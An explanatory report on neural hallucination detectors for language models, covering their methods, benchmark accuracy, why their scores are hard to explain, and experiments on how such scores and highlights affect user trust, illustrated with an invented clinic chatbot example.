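# Explaining the verdicts of neural hallucination detectors: opacity, user trust and methods of explanation

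## What does a hallucination detector do, and what does it tell the user?

A hallucination detector is a program that checks whether a language model's answer contains false or unsupported statements. It takes the answer, often with the question and any accompanying documents, and returns a verdict, which may be a label, a score or a set of marked words. Most detectors are neural networks. A detector may be a separate program or a small attachment to the generator, the model that wrote the answer. Developers use the verdict to hold an answer back or to send doubtful sentences to a human reviewer.

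### False, or merely unsupported

A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false, or that its source does not support, presented as if it were sound. The definition covers both faults because the word's meaning has widened over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) that the word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the original text. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, true or not. Once language models began answering questions without a source document, the word came to cover factual errors as well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use it in this wider sense, for plausible falsehoods, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

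An answer can contradict its source and still be true. In a hypothetical example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but it answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Researchers call a statement grounded if the supplied source supports it and ungrounded if not, whether or not it is true.

Grounding matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the generator along with the question. The generator should answer from those passages, so a detector can compare the answer with them.

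This report uses one invented example throughout. A patient asks a clinic's chatbot about one of the doctors. The retrieved passage reads "Dr Lee joined the clinic in 2015 after training in Leeds". The chatbot answers "Dr Lee joined the clinic in 2015 at the age of 34", and a detector returns a score of 0.87. The passage supports the date but not the age, though Dr Lee may well have been 34.

Even here, specialists could disagree about the right verdict. Liu and colleagues propose a formal definition under which an answer contains a hallucination only if it makes a claim that is false according to a chosen reference. A claim that the reference cannot settle counts as "unknown". Dr Lee's age would therefore not be a hallucination, unless someone also stipulates that whatever the passage omits is false. The annotators of RAGTruth, a widely used collection of RAG answers with human-marked errors,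 counted this kind of addition as hallucination, under the category "baseless information".

### What detectors read and what they return

Some detectors take only text as input. An entailment model takes two passages and returns the probability that one supports the other. Given the clinic's passage and the chatbot's sentence, it should return a low probability for the sentence as a whole. Fact-checking models such as AlignScore and MiniCheck are trained on labelled examples to do a similar job. Other text classifiers label each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. The experiments in *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations in answers that draw on software tools, include one such classifier, ModernBERT, which takes in the whole exchange and predicts a label for every token of the answer. A detector of this type could mark only "at the age of 34" in the chatbot's sentence.

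A second approach uses another large language model as a judge. The judge receives the passage and the answer, along with a prompt asking whether the passage supports the answer. It replies with a label or a score, sometimes with reasons. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) prompts a 14-billion-parameter judge once per sentence and calculates the score from the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible replies. Developers also tune models for judging, such as Lynx and Granite Guardian. Judges and text classifiers are not always clearly distinct, and in the comparison of detectors in *RAGognizer* (2026), Lynx and MiniCheck both run on versions of Llama 3.

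Consistency checks need no source at all. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, when the true date is in autumn. Nobody needs to know the true date to see that something is wrong. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, compares an answer with further samples from the same generator and returns a higher score the more they disagree. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning and then measures how widely the generator's probability spreads over the groups:

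H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the groups c.

Three equally likely birthdays give log 3, or about 1.1, and three identical ones give 0. The check requires several generations per question. Bouke points out that it also misses unsupported claims that the generator repeats every time. If the chatbot always says Dr Lee is 34, for example, the check finds nothing because the answers are perfectly consistent.

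Token probabilities are cheaper. A language model assigns a probability to each token it could write next, and perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of the answer's n tokens. High perplexity means that the model found its own wording improbable. Unfortunately an unsupported sentence can be as fluent as a supported one. Bouke therefore scores each sentence twice, with the source and without it, and takes the difference in average log-probability. Deleting the clinic's passage should make "2015" much less probable and barely affect "34". A small difference is the warning sign.

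Probes, finally, read the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a neural network holds for a word at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies every number in the list h by a learned weight, adds the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b).

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained such probes to score each token as the generator writes it. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it. The training labels came from a language model with web search, which checked every name, date and citation in thousands of answers; a human annotator agreed with it on 84 per cent of a sample of 50. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the answer-level version, which reads the hidden state at one position and returns one number for the whole answer. That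 position can come before the answer. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2024), Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar showed that internal signals predict some errors when the generator has read the question but not yet written anything.

A detector's training also determines which kind of error it detects. Obeso and colleagues trained their probe to detect errors about the world rather than contradictions of a supplied document. A probe of that kind might therefore not flag Dr Lee's age if it happens to be right, whereas an entailment model would flag it either way.

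### Access, and the size of the unit

Anyone can run a text classifier, a judge model or SelfCheckGPT on a closed commercial chatbot, because these methods need only the text it outputs. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, calls such methods black-box. It calls methods gray-box if they need token probabilities, as perplexity and semantic entropy do, and white-box if they need hidden states or other internals.

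Detectors need less access to the generator than these names suggest, because a second, open model can read the finished answer instead. None of Bouke's six scoring models wrote the answers they scored. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in ranking accuracy when it judged another model's output. In *Mycelium*, a meta-study of detectors and their benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) still ask researchers to report the substitution, because the signal comes from a different network than the one that wrote the answer.

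Verdicts also differ in the unit they apply to. Some detectors score the whole answer, some give a verdict on each claim, and some mark each sentence, phrase or token. Belikova and Rykov note that marks on words can be combined into a score for the answer, but nobody can recover the marks from the score. This matters for long answers because hallucinations in RAG often sit in short stretches of otherwise sound text, as Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) observe in *CORTEX*. A single score of 0.87 for the chatbot's whole sentence casts the same doubt on the correct date as on the invented age. Marked words show the patient where to look, whether or not they amount to an explanation.

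Scoring smaller parts of an answer can also improve the verdict on the whole answer. When Bouke judged each RAGTruth answer by its most suspicious sentence instead of its average, the detector ranked whole answers much better.

### How often they are right

Somebody must set a threshold to turn the detector's score into a decision. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the answer about Dr Lee, but at 0.9 it lets the answer through. A false alarm is a flag on a sound statement, and a miss is a hallucination that the detector doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

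Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector can have a high AUROC even if most of its flags are wrong. The best probes that Obeso and colleagues built reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on long answers, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the non-hallucinated entities, they caught only about 70 per cent of the hallucinated ones. At those rates, in a text with 100 names and dates, ten of them fabricated, the detector would catch seven fabrications, miss three and raise nine false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. AUROC does not show this because it does not depend on how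 common hallucinations are.

OpenHalDet gives the broadest current comparison. Li and colleagues ran their 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with full results for four open generators of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as correct or hallucinated. These are some of their AUROC figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | What it reads | Question answering | RAG | Summarization | Tool use |
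|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The generator's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Repeated samples | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated samples and their probabilities | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | Hidden states | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
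| CCS (direction found without labels) | Hidden states | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Access to hidden states can improve a detector's score but doesn't guarantee a good one, as the gap between SAPLMA and CCS shows. On Llama-3.2-3B, the three access groups had almost the same overall average, roughly 0.66. Scores also depend on which model generated the text. PRISM, another trained probe, scored 0.80 on RAG answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.60 on those from Qwen3-8B. Nearly all detectors do poorly on summarization.

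The benchmark leaves out trained text classifiers and separate judges, which compare an answer with its source most directly. Bouke tested several detectors on RAGTruth, sentence by sentence. Perplexity scored 0.66, the with-and-without-source difference 0.75, an entailment model 0.72, MiniCheck 0.83 and the judge 0.85. On short factual questions from another collection, the judge's score fell to 0.71, and the others scored lower. For a case like Dr Lee's, where there is a passage to check against, a judge or a trained fact-checker seems the better choice.

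The judge's 0.85 and SAPLMA's 0.78 are not comparable, even though both figures come from RAGTruth. Bouke ranked sentences against human-marked errors, while Li and colleagues ranked whole answers against labels from a language model. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score always describes a detector and a benchmark together. In their example, identical marks on a text score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the annotation unit and its metric. Semantic entropy's score also depends on the benchmark. It scores poorly in the table, but Obeso and colleagues measured 0.91 for it on short trivia questions with the same generator.

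### What there is to trust

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, treats trust as an attitude, a broad impression that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting a particular piece of advice. People can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces this idea to research on industrial automation and adds that the system's trustworthiness must be what causes the trust. A patient who trusts a detector because its page looks professional therefore does not have calibrated trust, even if the level of trust happens to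 match the detector's reliability.

The patient in the example can separately trust or distrust the chatbot in general, its answer about Dr Lee, and the detector. A useful detector lets the patient doubt one sentence from the chatbot while still trusting the chatbot in general. That works only if the patient also trusts the detector, but a patient who trusts it too much will reject true statements that it flags or believe false ones that it misses. Bouke also warns that using a detector can lead people to stop checking for themselves. The patient's behaviour alone does not show which of these the patient trusts. Someone who sees the 0.87 and repeats Dr Lee's age anyway may trust the chatbot more than the detector, or may not know what 0.87 means.

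## Why is it hard to say why a neural detector flagged an answer?

A patient who sees 0.87 beside the chatbot's sentence about Dr Lee might want to know which statement is wrong, what evidence it conflicts with, and what computation produced the score. The score shows none of this. It applies to the whole sentence, including both the correct date and the unsupported age. It also doesn't direct the patient to the clinic's passage. Even a reference to the passage would help little, because the passage gives no age at all rather than a different one, and the patient can confirm this only by reading all of it. The patient also can't tell from the score whether the detector compared the sentence with the passage, measured the probability of "34", or responded to something irrelevant such as the sentence's length.

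Some detectors show which part of an answer is in doubt, but not why. A token classifier, for example, might mark the phrase "at the age of 34". A reader could guess that it did so because the passage gives no age for Dr Lee. The passage does lack an age, but the detector might flag any sentence containing a two-digit number. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the verdict, and plausible if people find it convincing. Faithful explanations are hard to get even for small detectors whose weights can all be inspected.

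### Thousands of small contributions

A linear probe is the simplest case. Anyone with its weights can print every term of the sum w·h + b, which comes to about 1.9 for a score of 0.87. These terms account for the score completely, but there can be too many for anyone to make sense of. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes a probe called DRIFT that reads a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at four layers. It averages each layer's hidden states over the answer's tokens, then takes the difference between the averages for all six pairs of layers. Each difference is a list of 8,192 numbers, and two summary measures per pair bring the total to 49,164 inputs, each of which adds a small term to the sum.

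A large weight does not reliably mark an important input either. DRIFT's training penalizes large weights, which encourages the probe to spread a signal across overlapping inputs, and its inputs overlap by construction. For example, the change from layer 48 to layer 68 equals the sum of the changes from 48 to 56, 56 to 64 and 64 to 68. Raising the weights on the long step and lowering those on the three short steps by the same amount would leave every answer's score unchanged, so two probes could give the same verdicts while their weights suggested that different layers mattered.

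The inputs also have no names. In a loan-scoring model with the same formula, the inputs include income and existing debt, so each weight has a plain meaning. Position 2,071 in a hidden state has no such meaning, because the generator is trained to predict the next token, and nothing in that training reserves a position for ages or dates. A linear probe doesn't depend on the individual positions at all, since rotating h and w together leaves w·h unchanged. Some directions in a hidden state may still match concepts that people can name, but someone has to find them and check. The hidden state at "34" also carries information from earlier words, so a high score there could be due as much to "Dr Lee" or the patient's question as to the number.

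More elaborate detectors don't even have a fixed list of contributions. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, built a detector called CLAP that reads hidden states from every layer at the end of the answer. It compresses each layer to 128 numbers and passes them through a small transformer, so the effect of one layer depends on what the others contain. On Llama-7B, the larger version has about 1.1 million parameters. Suresh and colleagues leave the role of each layer to future work. On familiar data, CLAP did only slightly better than a linear probe on the last layer, with an average AUROC of 0.781 against 0.777 on Llama-7B. On topics absent from the training data, its advantage over last-layer probes ranged from about 1 to 6 per cent across five generators.

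### One label for several errors

The labels that detectors learn from also leave out distinctions between kinds of hallucination. Alansari and Luqman's (2025) survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, sorts hallucinations into several types. An answer can contradict its source, add to it, disregard an instruction (for instance, by replying in English to a request for an Arabic translation) or contain a reasoning error (for instance, by working out 5 + 5 × 5 as 50). A detector trained on yes-or-no labels has a single output for all of these. If the chatbot had written that Dr Lee joined in 2016, it would have contradicted the passage instead of adding to it, but the detector could still have returned 0.87.

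A detector can also give the same label to wrong answers that the generator produced in different ways. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts and blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They classed a wrong answer as driven by an association with the subject if the blocking shifted the model's prediction more than it did on average for correct answers. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. The remaining wrong answers were closer to guesses and depended little on the subject named in the prompt.

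Existing detectors told the guesses apart from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on the association-driven errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which often coincides with truth but isn't the same. If so, a high score means roughly that the generator had little stored about the person. That is a fair reason to doubt an unsourced claim about an obscure Dr Lee, but it doesn't help catch an error about Obama's birthplace. Association-driven errors made up 16 per cent of all wrong answers, but about 29 per cent for the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, which may be the ones people ask about most.

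### Confident errors

Many detectors use the generator's uncertainty as another proxy for error, so consistency checks and probability methods can both miss a mistake that the generator makes confidently.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, produced such mistakes on purpose. They trained small models on biographies of invented people and controlled how often a surname determined a fact such as birthplace. Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but their performance dropped sharply when the surname determined the fact 90 per cent of the time. The team then tested existing models on real questions, grouped by how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. On two open models, every detector they tried, including linear probes, got worse as this overlap grew, and most did barely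 better than chance in the group with the most overlap. GPT-5's stated confidence and consistency rose with the overlap.

The same weakness appears in medicine. Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, tested nine detectors on five vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The test set had 366 photographs from inside the digestive tract, with 12 questions each. A separate grading model called GREEN compared every answer with an expert-checked reference, and any answer short of full marks counted as a hallucination. Two of the detectors compared repeated samples, and six used token probabilities, in two cases together with samples. The ninth, ReXTrust, read hidden states from the generator's middle layer. These are the AUROC figures for five of the nine:

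| Detector | What it reads | MedGemma-4B | LLaVA-Med-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | MedGemma-27B | Lingshu-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Repeated samples | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated samples and their probabilities | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| MaxProb | The least probable token | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MaxEnt | The most uncertain token position | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
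| ReXTrust | Hidden states | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

ReXTrust beat the best alternative on every model, by 9.5 to 33.5 points on a 100-point scale. In one case, Lingshu-32B was given a picture of the caecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, and wrongly answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples. SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a contradiction score of only 0.105 out of 1, because the samples nearly all agreed. Token probabilities fail in the same way when the model puts most of its probability on the wrong word. SelfCheckGPT's score of 0.43 on Lingshu is below chance, so it tended to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones.

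Confident errors probably explain only part of the table. Lawal and colleagues counted an error as confident if at least 80 per cent of the samples agreed. Such errors made up 8.9 per cent of all hallucinated answers and 20.4 per cent of those from Lingshu. ReXTrust also had the advantage of training on up to 2,400 labelled endoscopy answers per generator, while the consistency and probability methods had no such training. The labels came from GREEN, the same model that graded the test, so some of ReXTrust's lead may come from learning GREEN's grading patterns. There is no separate score for ReXTrust on confident errors, so its overall lead doesn't show how many of them it catches.

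*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated errors separately. The study sampled three answers per question from four language models and called an error repeated if at least two of the three agreed. For instance, a model asked which sport Masahito Noto plays answered baseball all three times, although the correct answer was football. Repeated errors made up between 16 and 77 per cent of hallucinations, depending on the model and dataset. A score based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on errors that varied. Darshan and colleagues point out that this contrast is partly circular, because agreement also defined the two groups. When they measured variation across the full responses in ways that did not reuse the grouping calculation, the gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29.

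The study also tested a detector trained on internal signals from a single generation. This was possible for the two diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words over many steps. The detector reached 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. Internal signals therefore seem to catch some confident errors, though these remain harder to detect than other errors.

The detectors that did worse on endoscopy are easier to explain. MaxProb's score comes from the least probable token, so anyone can point to the word responsible. A consistency check can display the samples that disagree. ReXTrust, by contrast, uses a trained network to turn a grid of hidden-state values, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, into a score. A doctor who asked why it had flagged "Colon" would have no suspicious word or conflicting sample to look at.

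### Shortcuts

A trained detector can also learn what researchers call a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the labels in its dataset but has no bearing on whether the answer is sound. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a possible shortcut in RAGTruth, a dataset that mixes question answering, summarization and writing text from structured data (data-to-text). Annotators had marked 86 per cent of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers as hallucinated, against 52 per cent for question answering and 46 per cent for summaries. The team therefore tried a rule that ignores the answer and flags every data-to-text item, which scored an AUROC of 0.712. SAPLMA, the trained probe from OpenHalDet, had a published score of 0.704, and the two versions of ReDeEP, a more complex detector that also uses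 the model's internals, scored 0.733 and 0.746.

Matching scores don't prove that the detectors use the rule, but other evidence also suggests that they do. A simple probe could identify data-to-text prompts from the hidden states without error. When Dubanowska and colleagues ran SAPLMA, it scored 0.75 on the whole dataset but only 0.55 to 0.60 within each task. A linear probe scored 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks, so some real signal remains, but only 0.51 on a different dataset. If a detector does depend on the task, the faithful explanation of a flag is that the prompt contained structured data, and the user would learn nothing from it about the flagged sentence.

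The mix of tasks may also help explain why published results differ so widely. SAPLMA scored 0.78 on RAGTruth in OpenHalDet and 0.46 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, although the two studies also used different generators.

A classifier can partly predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) fed only the question to a separate language model with just 22.7 million parameters, then trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Across six datasets, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83. The classifier had no information from Llama itself, but some subjects are harder than others, and yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck. Probes on Llama's own hidden states appear to benefit from the same regularities.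 On one dataset, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when the test questions came from subject areas absent from its training data. Like those of Snyder and colleagues, these probes read the hidden state before the model answers, so a detector of this kind might flag a question about Dr Lee's age whatever number the chatbot gave.

A detector may also be responding to an answer's length, which may be a useful warning sign but does not make the answer false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer and vary more in length. On Llama-3.1-8B, the spread of lengths across ten samples gave an average AUROC of 0.75, against 0.77 for semantic entropy. Eigenscore, which measures how much the hidden states of several samples vary, also scored 0.75, and its correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral.

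Some labelling methods inflate the scores of detectors that track answer length. Many studies label an answer as hallucinated if it shares too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed this test even when correct. When a language model labelled the answers instead, Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral on one dataset dropped from 0.87 to 0.67.

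The clearest artefact is in HaluEval, a popular benchmark. Hussain and Kantarcioglu note that its prompts contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer. A baseline that compares only the wording of those answers, without access to the generator, scored 0.98. DRIFT scored 0.96 on the same material, but 0.62 when the generator had to write its own answers. DRIFT and SAPLMA still reached 0.91 on HaluBench, where the prompts do not contain the answers, so such shortcuts don't explain everything that trained probes detect.

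### Is 0.87 a probability?

A score of 0.87 means an 87 per cent chance that the answer is ungrounded only if the score is calibrated, that is, if about 87 per cent of all answers scoring around 0.87 are ungrounded. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration, since dividing every score by ten would turn 0.87 into 0.087 without changing the AUROC.

The frequency of errors matters as well. Suppose that the clinic's chatbot writes 1,000 answers, 5 per cent of them ungrounded, and that the detector catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the sound ones. It catches 40 of the 50 ungrounded answers and raises 95 false alarms among the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30 per cent, are right:

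P(ungrounded | flag) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30.

If half the answers were ungrounded, the same detector would raise 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 89 per cent of its flags would be correct. The endoscopy models hallucinated in 44 to 77 per cent of their answers, so the share of correct flags in that benchmark would be a poor estimate of the share for a chatbot that is usually right.

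A change in the error rate also distorts the score. Four of the six test collections in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study contain equal numbers of hallucinated and sound answers. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on such a collection, its score of 0.87 corresponds to odds of 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. At the clinic, the odds that an answer is ungrounded are 1 to 19 before the score is considered, instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 6.7 to 19, a probability of about 26 per cent. This correction assumes that the detector responds to the clinic's answers as it did to the training examples, which is doubtful if it has learned a shortcut.

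A generator's confidence values can be nearly the same for right and wrong answers. For LLaDA, one of the diffusion models that Darshan and colleagues tested, mean confidence on trivia questions was 0.951 when the answer was right and 0.950 when it was wrong.

Developers can recalibrate a detector by checking a sample of answers from their own service and recording how many are ungrounded at each score level. If 5 per cent of answers were ungrounded, they would have to check about 1,000 to find 50, and would probably have to start again whenever the clinic changed its chatbot.

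## Does an unexplained verdict lower trust?

Researchers commonly expect people to trust an automated verdict less when it comes without reasons. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, summarize earlier research as suggesting that transparency makes people more willing to accept AI support for their decisions. If the same holds for hallucination detectors, people will trust a detector that gives its reasons more than one that returns only a score such as 0.87.

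The best argument for this is practical. Suppose the patient has seen Dr Lee's age on the clinic's website and knows that the chatbot was right. Given a reason such as "the passage mentions no age", the patient could see that the detector had checked only the passage, and could ignore the flag. With only a score of 0.87, the patient can't easily check or contest the verdict. After seeing a few reasons, the patient might also work out that this detector flags anything the passage leaves out, whereas with scores alone they could at best count how often the detector turns out to be right.

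False alarms add to the problem. At the error rates in the previous section's clinic example, about 70 per cent of flags would be wrong. Users who can't see why a flag is wrong have some reason to discount every flag, when they might otherwise have discounted only that one.

Two older findings cited in *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) fit the argument. Kizilcec (2016) found that when people received a lower grade than they expected, some information about the grading procedure raised their trust. Vössing and colleagues (2022) found that trust rose when an AI system gave information about its reasoning and fell when it gave information about its uncertainty, which is what a detector's score provides.

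The claim that an unexplained verdict lowers trust concerns trust in the detector, but most experiments measure trust in the chatbot or its answer. A flag is supposed to lower trust in the answer, so a drop in that trust may mean that the detector is working. A direct test would show two groups the same answers with the same flags, including some wrong flags, and give only one group the reasons for them. It would then measure trust in the detector and in the chatbot separately. None of the studies cited here does this, so the claim rests on inference from related studies.

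### What people take a score to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, combined interviews, a survey and an experiment on what they call factuality indicators, marks that help a user judge a chatbot's answer. They first held hour-long interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The interviewees looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Some labelled the chatbot's confidence as high or low, and others gave it as 85 or 30 per cent.

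All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between readings during their interview.

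These readings matter because they lead to different behaviour. Warren and colleagues point out that someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check less than someone who reads it as "85% likely correct". A high hallucination score is a warning, so a patient used to confidence percentages could also misread 0.87 as reassuring.

The interviews also support the claim most directly, since people asked for reasons. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed exact, but some called percentages vague because the system didn't show how it had calculated them. Participants often wanted sources alongside the confidence rating to see what it was based on. They preferred short excerpts to bare links, partly because excerpts took less effort to check. One participant suggested putting the less certain parts of an answer in bold, with a request to fact-check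 them.

The reactions of eight young people to mock-ups can show that some people are confused, but not how many. The survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly covered how they check answers, but not what they think a percentage means. Of these adults, 94.7 per cent said they checked answers some of the time but not always. They mostly looked for more information online, read the chatbot's sources or checked what other internet users had said. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common methods, although 79 per cent said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question. Only 10 per cent gave chatbots the top rating for providing enough information to judge whether an answer was trustworthy, while 43 per cent chose "somewhat".

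### Small effects on trust

People may ask for an explanation without trusting a system any less when they don't get one. To measure what indicators do to trust, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and the screenshot had one of six designs:

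- no indicator
- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a confidence percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed

Participants rated their trust in the chatbot's responses from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated their trust again. In the first ratings, the type of indicator accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained. Participants trusted responses with percentages least. Trust was 0.13 standard deviations higher with confidence labels and 0.16 higher with source icons, both very small differences. No other difference in trust between the designs was statistically significant.

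Labels earned the most trust, even though a label reading "high confidence" explains no more than a percentage does. This makes it harder to attribute the low rating for percentages to the lack of an explanation. The labels did come with the words "Learn more", which may have suggested that reasons were available, although participants saw a screenshot and couldn't click on them. The design with source icons and a sentence came closest to explaining its verdict. In its low-confidence version, for instance, the chatbot warned that few sources listed the same instructions. People who saw this design gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer, but they did not trust the chatbot significantly more than people who saw a percentage.

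Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Correctness now accounted for 48.5 per cent of the variation in trust that the other factors did not explain, and trust in right and wrong answers differed by almost two standard deviations. Before they knew, participants had barely distinguished the two, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and that of wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence, so the confidence shown affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Because the experimenters had varied confidence independently of correctness, following the indicator could not have helped anyone judge the answers.

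Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust also fell more after a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because the indicator had led them to expect a correct answer. They connect this with algorithm aversion (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the tendency to lose trust in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake. A simpler reason may be that high-confidence indicators had generally raised trust to begin with, so it had further to fall.

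A hallucination detector makes the equivalent of a confident error when it misses a hallucination and gives it a reassuringly low score. If the finding carries over, misses could reduce trust in a detector more than unexplained flags do. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, but a more cautious detector would raise more false alarms.

Indicators can probably have a larger effect than the experiment found. Each participant saw one screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the indicator closely. Participants also trusted the medical answers less than the others, and indicators seemed to have weaker effects there, although survey respondents had said they most wanted to know about uncertainty on health topics.

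Some people continue to trust a system after it makes errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about their everyday experience. Of the 187 who used language models, 49 per cent said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a minor fall and 31 per cent a significant loss. Some of the last group apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination. About 11 per cent of participants deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted the information completely if it was fine to be wrong, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct. These answers are self-reported and concern language models, and people may react differently to a detector's mistakes.

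### Marking the doubtful words

Highlighting shows people which parts of a text are in doubt, but not why. If a lack of information lowers trust, highlights should raise it. They do in some experiments, but in others they have no effect or lower trust.

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, participants read an answer about Beyoncé's films beside a source text that they were to treat as accurate. The team had written the answer so that about half of it was wrong. Participants first rated the plain answer, then six versions with factuality scores. Two versions coloured every part of the answer on a scale from red to green, two coloured only the low-scoring parts, and two added the numerical scores. In each pair, one version scored whole phrases and the other scored smaller terms, mostly single words.

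All six versions raised trust in the system that had produced the answer, from 2.63 on a seven-point scale to between 3.21 and 3.62. In the second experiment, which used a medical question and a question about human resources, five of the six raised trust. Colouring every phrase raised it most, from 2.75 for the plain answer to 3.67. The version with a number on each term did not raise trust significantly, and people found the answer harder to check with the numbers than without them. This counts against showing the patient a bare 0.87, even beside the right words.

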